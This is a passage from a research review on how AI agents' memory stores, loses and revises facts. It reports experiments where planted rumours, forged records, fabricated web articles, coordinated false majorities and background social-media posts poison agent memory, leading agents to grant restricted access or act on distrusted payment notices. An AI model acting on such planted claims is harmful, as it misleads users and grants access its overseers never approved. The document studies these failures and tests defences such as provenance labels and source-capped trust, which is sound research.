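- In misinformation, a conflicting value comes from a source that may be reliable, like a user's correction, or unreliable, like a rumour or an outdated tool output.
- In consolidation strength, the original fact has more or less support before the challenge arrives.
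- In reconsolidation, the conversation brings up the old fact just before the new evidence, because recalling a memory can briefly make it easier to change.

The consolidation-strength test comes closest to testing whether experience protects an agent. ("Consolidation" here means the strengthening of a memory, as in psychology, not the rewriting of text.) A fact confirmed in several conversations should survive a weak challenge better than one mentioned only once, but it should still give way to strong evidence.

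Ding and Wu fed the conversations, in order, to six memory systems, then had the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer questions from what each system retrieved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Plasticity covers the episodes where the system should have accepted a change, and stability covers those where it should have kept the original value.

| Memory system | Plasticity | Stability | Consolidation-strength test | Questions about sources and conflicts |
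|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 | 96.4 | 64.5 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 64.5 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 46.8 |
| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 41.9 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 | 57.1 | 33.9 |
| Mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 33.9 | 17.7 |

A-MEM did well on both measures, so a system doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. Cognee was more conservative and missed more valid changes than A-MEM. Mem0 did badly on both, which suggests that it often lost the relevant information rather than updating too rarely or too readily.

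These scores count every question about an episode, including what the earlier value was and who supplied the new one, so they are broader than the rates of accepting true claims and rejecting false ones. A system could keep the right value and still lose points on stability by forgetting where a rumour came from. The consolidation-strength score also combines weak and strong challenges, so we can't tell from A-MEM's 96.4% how it did on each.

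Ding and Wu warn that scores on the four designs correlate at 0.85 or higher across the six systems, so each design mostly measures general competence. Graphiti's best result was 75.0% on consolidation strength, and they suggest that its network of linked facts helps it retain accumulated evidence. But in a second set of 40 episodes with new subjects, consolidation strength was Graphiti's worst result, at 66.7%. A-MEM again had the highest overall score and Mem0 the lowest.

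The systems differ more by type of question than in overall accuracy. LangMem and Graphiti had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.2% and 62.5%, but LangMem was better at giving the current value (80% to 66%) and Graphiti was better at giving the previous one (96% to 68%). The purchasing assistant would more often get the supplier's latest status right with LangMem. With Graphiti, it would more often get the previous status right, which it would need in order to undo a false update.

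Changes spread across conversations were hard to follow. In 12 episodes, one conversation gave the reason for a change and a later one gave the new value. A model using a simple search over the stored conversations answered 29% of questions about these episodes, compared with 79% for the others. Adding the order of the conversations barely helped. When Ding and Wu supplied the right conversations directly, the same model answered 90%, so the search had missed part of the evidence. True corrections are often split this way, with a remark in one meeting and a decision in the next, while a planted falsehood can arrive in one complete sentence.

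### Losing the source

The most consistent failure was losing track of where claims came from. With Mem0, the model correctly answered only 17.7% of questions about sources and conflicting values. The same model got 66.1% right when it read the full conversations, so some of the errors reflected the difficulty of the questions, but most came from Mem0's memory. Ding and Wu also read each wrong answer to the source questions. In every system, six to nine were model errors, because the retrieved text contained the source. Wrong answers where the retrieved text lacked the source ranged from one for Cognee and two for A-MEM to 20 for Mem0.

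People also forget where they heard a claim, as in the sleeper effect, but a database can label each record with its origin. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) applies the psychological theory of source monitoring by storing each claim with its evidence and a record of whether it counts as fact. The design beat existing memory systems on two tests of long conversations.

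In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how memory systems lose the sources of claims. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair contain the same claim, for example that a user lives in Seattle. In one, the user makes the claim, and in the other it comes from a source that shouldn't settle the matter, such as a third party's report. They combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven language models.

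In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims from the weaker sources were stored in memory as if they had full authority. The remaining combination stored none of those claims. On average, the systems left out 74% of the weakly sourced claims, stored 18% with too much authority and stored 8% with the right status. About two-thirds of the weakly sourced claims they stored therefore had too much authority. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, 56% of claims gained undue authority. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker's identity and any uncertainty, the figure fell to 10%.

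### How remarks become facts

Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this on an agent that decides whether employees may open restricted files. A fictional employee, Alice, has the lowest clearance, "viewer", but someone remarks in passing that she has become an administrator. Mem0 and LangMem both turned the remark into a plain statement about Alice in all ten trials, and again with five different wordings, while a store that kept each message word for word never did.

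The 100% figure counts stored records that no longer mention a speaker, which isn't the same as losing a hedge, and most of the remarks were casual rather than doubtful. A stricter count looked for records without any marker of uncertainty, and found them for four or five of the five wordings with each of four language models behind Mem0. Kwon's test of Zep, a hosted service that uses Graphiti, is better evidence of lost hedges because it used real ones. Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact in 12 attempts, but it stored 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone as flat facts.

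Kwon then skipped the memory system and put the false claim about Alice directly into the agent's prompt in different wordings. The table shows how often the agent granted access it should have refused. An agent that fully believed the claim would score 81%, because of the mix of requests.

| How the prompt put the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
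|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

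The agents mostly followed confidently worded claims, regardless of source, and gave less weight to hedged ones. The main exception was the hedge "reportedly". Claude Sonnet usually noticed the word but granted access anyway, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama dropped it from their reasoning. A newer model, GPT-5.4, did much better, granting access on such hearsay only 5% of the time.

A simple readiness to grant access can't explain the results. When Kwon reversed the situation, making Alice an administrator whom the prompt confidently called a viewer, all three models tested refused every legitimate request. The main pattern also held for an agent that approves expenses, although some models discounted hedges less there.

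The experiment shows that naming a source in a sentence gives little protection when nothing else in the context helps the model judge that source. It doesn't show that agents disregard sources, because these agents had no evidence that users were unreliable and couldn't tell from the text that the official record was a forgery.

Outdated facts also led to wrongly granted requests, with no attacker involved. In another set of sessions, Alice really had been promoted, and later lost the role. When the same session included the loss, both products updated their records and Claude Sonnet made no wrong grants. When it didn't, both kept the promotion as a plain fact, and Claude wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though each percentage comes from only 16 requests. Neither product could have detected a change missing from its input, but neither marked the promotion as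 possibly out of date.

Kwon worked alone and built a small number of scenarios by hand, so the results demonstrate a mechanism but don't show how often it causes harm in practice. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones.

### Warnings, labels and second sources

Keeping the original wording in memory helps only if the model takes that wording into account. With the word-for-word store, Claude Sonnet stopped granting Alice access, but the other four models granted it as often as before. Instructing the memory system to keep any doubt in the stored statement itself worked better. Wrong grants on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that deserved confidence.

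Kwon also tried adding warnings when the agent read the record. A note that the clearance was unverified cut Claude Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18%, but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. An instruction not to trust the record brought wrong grants to zero in all five models. However, when the record was correct, the same instruction made all five pass every request to a human instead of deciding, so it prevented wrong grants by stopping the agents from using their memory at all.

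Three of the models recovered their judgement when Kwon gave them a reliable staff directory alongside the false memory. They decided every request correctly and passed none to a human. Kwon guaranteed that the directory was right, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is outdated or poisoned as well.

Zhan and colleagues got better results from labels. They tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on actions that a stored claim did or didn't authorise. The d′ column shows discrimination, calculated from their two rates with the standard formula.

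| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% | 0.0 |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% | 0.3 |
| The claim with a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% | 0.0 |
| The claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% | 1.7 |
| The claim with its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% | 2.0 |

Without the source, models acted on forbidden and permitted claims equally often. The general warning halved both rates, so it made models less willing to act on any claim but no better at telling the two kinds apart. Only the labels made them much better at that. The labels may have worked better than Kwon's "unverified" note because they specify what an agent may do with a claim, which "unverified" leaves the model to work out. The models were also newer than Kwon's, which may account for some of the difference.

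The researchers supplied the labels in the table, so the labels were correct. In a complete system, a model identified the message behind each stored claim, and fixed rules assigned a label based on its source. With this system, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the rate of permitted actions stayed at about 40%.

The labels record how much authority a claim has, not whether it is true. Under the rules in this experiment, anything the user says carries full authority, even if it is wrong, and nothing from a tool does. The purchasing assistant would therefore not drop the supplier because of the competitor's web page. It would also wait for a person's approval before acting on the certifying body's true notice. This is reasonable for large orders, but the person still has to judge which claims are true.

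### Weighing claims by their source

A memory can give a claim a weight instead of allowing or forbidding its use. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each report has a reliability r, and when a fact has two possible values, the report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r).

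When every report had the same r, this memory predicted the current value correctly 67% of the time, slightly worse than the 74% achieved by simply keeping the latest value. Repetition and recency shifted its beliefs regardless of how trustworthy the source was. When r matched each source's true reliability, its predictions were correct 100% of the time. A long record of reports improved the memory's accuracy only when the memory also had information about who had made them.

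Singh first had a language model estimate each claim's reliability, r, from its wording. This worked in conversations where confident speakers tended to be right. But the model gave confidently worded false claims an average reliability of 0.96, so anyone who controls the text can control the score. Singh then capped r according to the channel a claim came through, whatever its wording. In a simulation, 50 false reports from a channel with a cap of 0.2 failed to overturn four trusted ones, whereas they succeeded every time against a memory that went by the majority.

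The formula explains both this success and its drawback. At r = 0.2, each report multiplies the odds of its claim by a quarter, so repeating the claim makes it less believable. At 0.5, reports have no effect, and above 0.5, enough reports will make the memory accept the claim. The memory therefore treats reports from a channel capped below 0.5 as evidence against their claims, much like the agent in Olsson's model that mistakes an honest source for a dishonest one. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a cap of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

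The cap also failed when a falsehood passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's higher rating. The defence worked only if the claim kept the low rating of its original source. Singh assigned the ratings by hand and tested them mainly on artificial data, so a working system would need a way to derive them, for example from a history of checked outcomes.

### Noticing that a fact no longer holds

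The changes in these tests were mostly explicit, but people rarely announce that something they said months ago is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such changes without being told. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant should no longer recommend a cycling route.

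*STALE* has 400 such conflicts within histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half, the new message concerns the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the broken leg. Each conflict comes with three tasks: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that assumes it does, and an ordinary request that depends on the new situation. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, first for changes to the same fact and then for changes to a related one.

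| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92, 69 | 30, 14 | 71, 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35, 9 | 2, 2 | 29, 17 |
| LightMem | 52.5, 21.5 | 1, 0.5 | 23.5, 7.5 |
| A-MEM | 13.5, 8 | 0, 0 | 7.5, 1.5 |
| CUPMem | 91, 89 | 78, 75 | 32, 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the existing systems, averaging 55.2%. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but mostly complied with requests that assumed the fact was still true. A buyer who asks the purchasing assistant to "reorder from our certified supplier" is making this kind of request.

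Four of the five existing memory systems averaged below 10%. A-MEM got 5.1%, although it had scored 88.4% overall on MemProbe. Among other differences between the two tests, the conflicts in *STALE* are much better hidden, and Chao and colleagues ran the memory systems on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Without a memory system, GPT-4o-mini scored only 8.7%, even though it read a shortened history that kept the relevant conversations and left out some unrelated ones. A-MEM's result on MemProbe also fell, from 88.4% to 72.8%, when a weaker model read its records. A memory system's score therefore depends partly on the model that uses it.

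Chao and colleagues traced what went wrong in LightMem, the best of the five. For the direct questions and the requests that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. Even with that evidence available, it got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the requests wrong. The problem began when the new evidence first arrived. LightMem found the matching old record in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those records for updating, so both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. This failure differs from crowding out because the correction reached the context and the model still didn't use it.

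When new information arrives, their own prototype, CUPMem, looks for old records that the information might affect, including records on related subjects, and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, it averaged 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the plain model. It did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, and it relies on a list of subjects that its designers fixed in advance.

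In *STALE*, the new information is always true and always overrides the old. A system that treated every old record as outdated would do well on the direct questions, so the test measures plasticity but barely measures stability. CUPMem's approach could even help an attacker. One planted remark about the supplier's certificate might lead it to retire the March check, and then the approvals that depend on it.

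Memory systems can use dates to decide which record is current, but a wrong date can lead a model to follow an outdated record. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a correct current value, such as the room for a meeting, along with an outdated note. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the note when it looked old. Dating the note later than the correct value raised the rate at which this model followed it by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 26 points for the smallest model. A date just one day later was enough. The larger models understood dates better, so a wrong date misled them more. Software should therefore record when a claim arrived and keep that separate from any date in the claim.

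### What a store has to keep

Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on what its memory kept. Kwon's companion paper, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), tested this by letting a model reach a wrong conclusion, compressing its memory to a fixed size and then pointing out the error. When the memory kept the conclusion but not the source material behind it, the model repeated the wrong answer, whereas a model with an empty memory declined to answer. When the same space held the source material instead, the model could correct the error, provided the material was short and easy to identify. A small model and a leading one failed at the same point, so a more capable model won't make up for missing records.

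The purchasing assistant should record that a buyer checked the certifying body's register in March and found a certificate valid until a given date, rather than just "supplier certified". If someone later disputes the certificate, the record shows where to look, how old the information is and what kind of evidence should change it.

An agent also needs to keep records it no longer accepts as true. *MoM* (2026) notes that a memory which overwrites old values can't reverse a wrong update. It instead gives the agent a single current value for everyday use and keeps each earlier value, with its source and a link to whatever replaced it. If the competitor's claim displaced the March check, a buyer could find the check again and restore it. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) similarly separates keeping a claim from accepting it as fact. The assistant could then store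 the competitor's claim as an open question, without acting on it, and compare it with later evidence.

Restoring one record may not be enough if others depend on it. After reading that the certificate had lapsed, the assistant might have noted that the supplier was risky, moved its orders elsewhere and written a rule to avoid small valve makers. *PACMI* (2026) tracks which records depend on which, so that doubt about one can lower the validity of those based on it. This revives truth maintenance, an older AI idea in which a program withdraws a conclusion when one of its premises fails. *PACMI* uses degrees of validity instead of a yes or no, and the agent takes them into account when it retrieves records.

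Keeping the origins of claims also helps an assistant count evidence. If three websites repeat the competitor's story, the memory would show that all three reports trace back to one source with a stake in the matter, and that the opposing claim comes from the official register. Without the origins, it would show only three reports against one check. An assistant that had the origins could settle the matter by checking the register again.

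## Experiments on errors that agents repeat and pass on

When an agent acts on a false record, it creates a new record of what it did, and other agents may read what it writes, so one error can become many. In most of the single-agent experiments below, nobody tries to mislead the agent, and the errors it learns are its own. In the experiments on groups and on background activity, the researchers plant falsehoods, as a manipulator would.

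### Copying past work

Many agents store each finished task with its output, then retrieve the most similar past tasks as examples for new ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patients' health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network of connected devices.

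The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. This doesn't prove that the agent was copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. So they also ran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better immediately. When it stored everything it did, or everything a language model approved, the gap between the two runs also grew over time, which suggests that old errors were producing new ones.

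Another test added random errors to the driving agent's starting memory. The agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even when it stored nothing new. Copying bad examples was therefore enough to lower performance, even without new errors building up in memory.

The table shows how success depended on what the agents stored. The language model's approval was a rough check, which for the health-record agent was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict check compared each output with the right answer, standing in for a careful human reviewer.

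| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that passed the rough check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with unhelpful examples deleted | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Tasks that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful examples deleted | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

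The health-record and driving agents performed worse when they stored every task than when they stored nothing. Storing only correct work helped all three agents, and so did deleting examples that had led to poor results. Once an agent had retrieved an example several times, the software averaged the scores of the tasks that used it and deleted the example if the average was too low. Some of the deleted examples had looked relevant but were poor guides to the new task.

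The same deletion rule made two of the three agents worse when it relied on the rough check, because an inaccurate check also deletes good examples. This fits the theoretical argument that checked outcomes are the most useful kind of experience, but a working agent seldom has correct answers to check against. Deleting examples based on their results could in principle remove a planted example too, but only after the agent had used it several times.

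The health-record agent scored higher with a smaller memory. When the software also removed examples that the agent rarely retrieved, the agent scored 42.9% with 248 records, compared with 38.9% with 1,012.

### How a deleted rule can return

Some agents also turn their past work into general rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule could reproduce itself. For example, the purchasing assistant might wrongly conclude that it should always order valves through a distributor because direct orders get lost.

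1. The assistant retrieves the rule and orders through a distributor.
2. The valves arrive, and the software stores the order as a success.
3. A model later looks for lessons in the stored orders, without seeing the original rule.
4. It notices that the successful orders all went through distributors, and writes the same rule again.

Deleting the first rule doesn't change the stored orders or remove any rules the model has already drawn from them. The assistant stopped placing direct orders, so no record shows that one would have worked.

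Wang and colleagues split the chance that one faulty rule leads to another into three parts. Let q be the chance that the records used to write a new rule include work done while a faulty rule was in the agent's context. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty, and η the chance that the software stores that faulty rule. The probability that a faulty rule enters memory this way is qαη. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, that is 18% each time the agent writes a rule. Deleting the original rule does not necessarily lower q, α or η. Leaving out the affected records would bring q to zero, but the software would have to identify them. Rejecting every faulty rule would bring η to zero, but that requires a way to recognise the faults.

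The formula implies only that faulty rules can return, not that they multiply or that a new rule inherited its fault from the old one.

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores past tasks and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it either shows the agent relevant records or has a model write guidance from them and discards the guidance after the task. They compared this design with agents that stored records, rules or both. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new ones with its memory frozen. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping and school science experiments. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed.

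| Model and tasks | No memory | Records | Rules | Both | Rules discarded after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, science | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
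| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, household | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Every form of memory helped on average. But agents that stored both rules and records did worse than agents that stored only records in seven of the nine settings, and worse than agents with no memory in one. Discarding the rules after use gave the best result in eight of the nine.

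Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its records on each task, which may explain some of its lead. A closer comparison used the same way of writing guidance and varied only whether the guidance was stored. Storing the guidance lowered Llama's success rate from 55% to 27% on household tasks and from 46% to 34% on shopping tasks. Qwen's fell by 3 percentage points on household tasks and 7 on shopping tasks.

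These results are good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but they don't show that the rules reproduce. The harm may come from agents retrieving a rule for a task it doesn't fit. In a shopping test, having GPT-5.5 screen each new rule before storage raised the success rate of a rules-only memory from 39% to 46%, but adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56% to 44%.

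The direct evidence for the loop is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents did at least 5 points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely (by up to 55 points) to be flagged if they came from work done under a flagged rule. But hard tasks could cause both flags, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules were in each group or provide a way to judge how much of the gap is due to chance. They present the audit as descriptive and don't claim that it establishes a cause.

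Only one test used deliberately wrong rules. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 app-based tasks without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones, so it completed about one task fewer with wrong rules than with none. The rules couldn't change during the test, so it couldn't show whether a wrong rule would come back after deletion. The skill-building study that Lin and colleagues describe comes closer to showing this, because removing the harmful skills alone recovered little of the lost performance.

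Discarding rules wouldn't stop a manipulator who plants false records of completed tasks, as in the attacks on Hermes, because a model would read those records each time it wrote new guidance.

### Agreeing with a false majority

An agent can also pick up an error from other agents. Researchers have compared this with the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. It is named after Nelson Mandela, whom some people remember dying in prison in the 1980s, although he became president of South Africa and died in 2013.

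Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then read a discussion in which other agents, following the researchers' instructions, all supported the same wrong answer. The agents had no particular roles in one version and five roles in the other, including an expert who endorsed the wrong answer and a doubter who came to accept it.

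The model answered again either in the same conversation or later, when it could see only a short summary of what it had concluded from the discussion. The second test simulates consolidation but not retrieval, because the researchers gave the summary directly to the model. Xu and colleagues took the questions each model had got right on its own and calculated the share it now got wrong. The table gives this share for selected models after a discussion among agents without roles.

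| Model | In the same conversation | From the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that some models turn the group's account into a lasting belief. For most of those models, the error rate was high and stayed high, and it rose only for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 recovered almost completely, and it made fewer errors overall when working from the summary (14%) than it had alone (18%).

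After the discussion with assigned roles, GPT-5's shift towards the false answer fell even further, from 31.03% in the same conversation to 1.67% from the summary. The 1.67% is doubtful because the paper also reports that GPT-5 got 39% of all questions wrong in that condition. It had got 18% wrong alone, so even if it repeated all those errors, a shift of 1.67% could raise the total only to about 19%. In that condition, the figures for most of the other models conflict in the same way. The figures for the group without roles are consistent and show the same recovery in GPT-5.

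Xu and colleagues credit GPT-5 with strong self-correction but don't show how it worked. GPT-5 may have recorded the other agents' arguments in its summaries without accepting them, unlike the memory systems that dropped hedges and sources in storage. Or it may have gone along with the group only while the group was present. Comparing summaries from different models would help distinguish these explanations.

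Knowing the subject gave surprisingly little protection during the discussion. On average, the models got only 9% of general-knowledge questions wrong when they answered alone, yet discussion in the group without roles led them to change 48% of their right answers to wrong ones. When they answered from the summary, they changed 24%. The drop was smaller on specialised subjects, from 59% in the discussion to 50% from the summary.

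Larger groups weren't always more persuasive. When the agents had roles, groups of six had the most influence, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that so much coordinated agreement looked suspicious to the models. If so, the models could sometimes recognise manipulation, but only when the agreement was excessive.

### False claims after their source leaves

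In those experiments, errors affected only one agent's answers. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed false claims through groups of six agents. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. In each of ten rounds, the agents read messages from their neighbours, searched a simulated web and updated a private memory. The fabricator published articles supporting the claim, and so did any agent that had accepted it.

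The 540 claims all concerned things that don't exist, from the ordinary, such as a new member of a pop group, to the impossible, such as a largest prime number. When asked directly, models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. It averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B.

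Some of the difference may come from the fabricator. It normally ran on the same model as the agents it was trying to convince, so agents that are hard to fool may have faced a more persuasive fabricator. When the small model Qwen3-8B was the fabricator, in a sample of 100 claims, acceptance was 10% for Opus and 31% for GPT-5.5, compared with 47% and 52% in the main tests with the same network.

Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator halfway through to test whether its claims would persist without it. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claims had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points. They ran this test on only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

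The falsehood's survival doesn't show that the agents kept it in memory, because the fabricator's articles stayed online and every agent searched for the claim again in each round. In separate tests with Qwen3-8B, agents that could only search accepted 85% of claims, while agents with conversation and memory but no search accepted 30%. Agents with memory alone accepted 7%, but they had no messages or search results to remember. No test removed the false articles along with the fabricator, which would have left the agents with only what they had stored or could tell one another.

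The honest agents also did little to sustain belief in the falsehood by republishing it. Acceptance was 83% when they never published anything and 84% when they published what they believed. The fabricator's own articles were enough, partly because the other web pages covered related subjects without mentioning the invented thing, so nothing contradicted those articles.

Yu and colleagues then introduced corrections after the fabricator had gone. A refutation article, which had to compete with the false ones for three search results, lowered acceptance from 84% to 57%. A platform notice sent to every agent, stating that the claim was false, lowered it to 28%. So the beliefs could change, although many survived even a direct correction. The notice gave no evidence, however, and nobody tested whether a false notice would have persuaded the agents to abandon a true claim.

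The false claims also affected the agents' later advice. At the end of some trials, the researchers asked each agent to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as wristbands. The invented item appeared in 15% of Claude Opus 5's answers, 36% of GPT-5.5's and 76% of Qwen3-32B's. Letting the agents search again lowered these rates only slightly.

### Posts that an agent reads in the background

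The agents in those networks had instructions to consider a particular claim. A personal agent can take in a falsehood without such instructions, since some agents regularly check email, news feeds or social sites on their own. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which runs these checks in the same session as its conversations with the user. What the agent reads stays in its context, even if the user never sees it.

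Researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts on it. Some posts recommended software with a known security flaw, some promoted a risky choice between fictional financial services, and others cited academic papers that don't exist. The posts contained no hidden instructions. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with five different personalities.

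The first test took place in the same session, right after the agent had read a post. Posts misled the agent more when commenters agreed with them than when a moderator had written them. When both were true, the agent with a bold personality followed the post 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test true posts, so the sceptical agent may have been less likely to believe any post, true or false.

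In the next tests, the agent either read only a false post or browsed a feed of 20 posts, one of them false. It then did some unrelated work, after which the user, without mentioning the post, asked it to save its notes. In a new session, the agent got a task that the false claim could affect. The table shows how often the agent saved the claim and how often it later acted on it.

| User's request | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one in 20 | Misled later, one in 20 |
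|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The agent saved the claim only when the user asked it to, so an ordinary request turned a passing exposure into a lasting record. After the strongest request, letting the agent search the web during the later task reduced the misled share from 76% to 42% for the single post and from 18% to 11% for the feed. The agent chose whether to search, and in the first test it sometimes kept trusting the post after searching.

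Other posts made the agent less likely to save the false one, so they can crowd it out before storage as well as at retrieval. The experiments didn't measure how many true posts the agent saved.

Each percentage is also based on only 45 runs, one for each combination of nine false posts and five personalities. OpenClaw's developers have since proposed removing uneventful background checks from the session's history. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reduces the problem but does not end it, because the agent still reads outside material in the same context it uses for the user's work.

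The purchasing assistant could pick up the competitor's claim in the same way while checking a trade forum overnight. If a buyer asked it at the end of the next day to save anything useful, it could store the claim in memory as one of the day's findings. The buyer would have no reason to question the post, because only the assistant had read it.

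## Experiments that warn or train models against falsehoods

Researchers have also deliberately given models experience of manipulation by warning them, showing them refuted examples, training them on labelled falsehoods and storing lessons from past attacks. Most of these methods make attacks succeed less often, but some do so mainly by making models less likely to act on anything.

### Acting on notices that a model distrusts

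Kanaan and colleagues tested warnings on models that take actions. They created 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a harmless genuine notice from the same organisation. Of the false notices, 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule or location, and the other 79 asked for payments or details such as passwords, as ordinary scams do. A model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice required, and the model could use simulated tools to submit forms, send payments, message people or add calendar events.

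When given no warning, the five models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest of the five, refused every scam-like notice but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it rated them only 1.7 on average. The other four models also acted on 65% to 99% of the real attacks they distrusted, which came from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages.

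Models act on notices they distrust partly because users ask them to. In a follow-up, the user forwarded the details and asked the model to handle the notice as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and the share of distrusted notices that models acted on fell from 67% to 27%. But correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. Adding scam-like spelling mistakes and urgent wording to the notices lowered the ratings by about one point but harmful actions by only 5 percentage points.

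These results show that a model's stated distrust poorly predicts what it will do. Acting despite doubts isn't always a mistake, though, because a user who asks for a payment may know something the model doesn't. The study also didn't record whether a model warned the user before going ahead.

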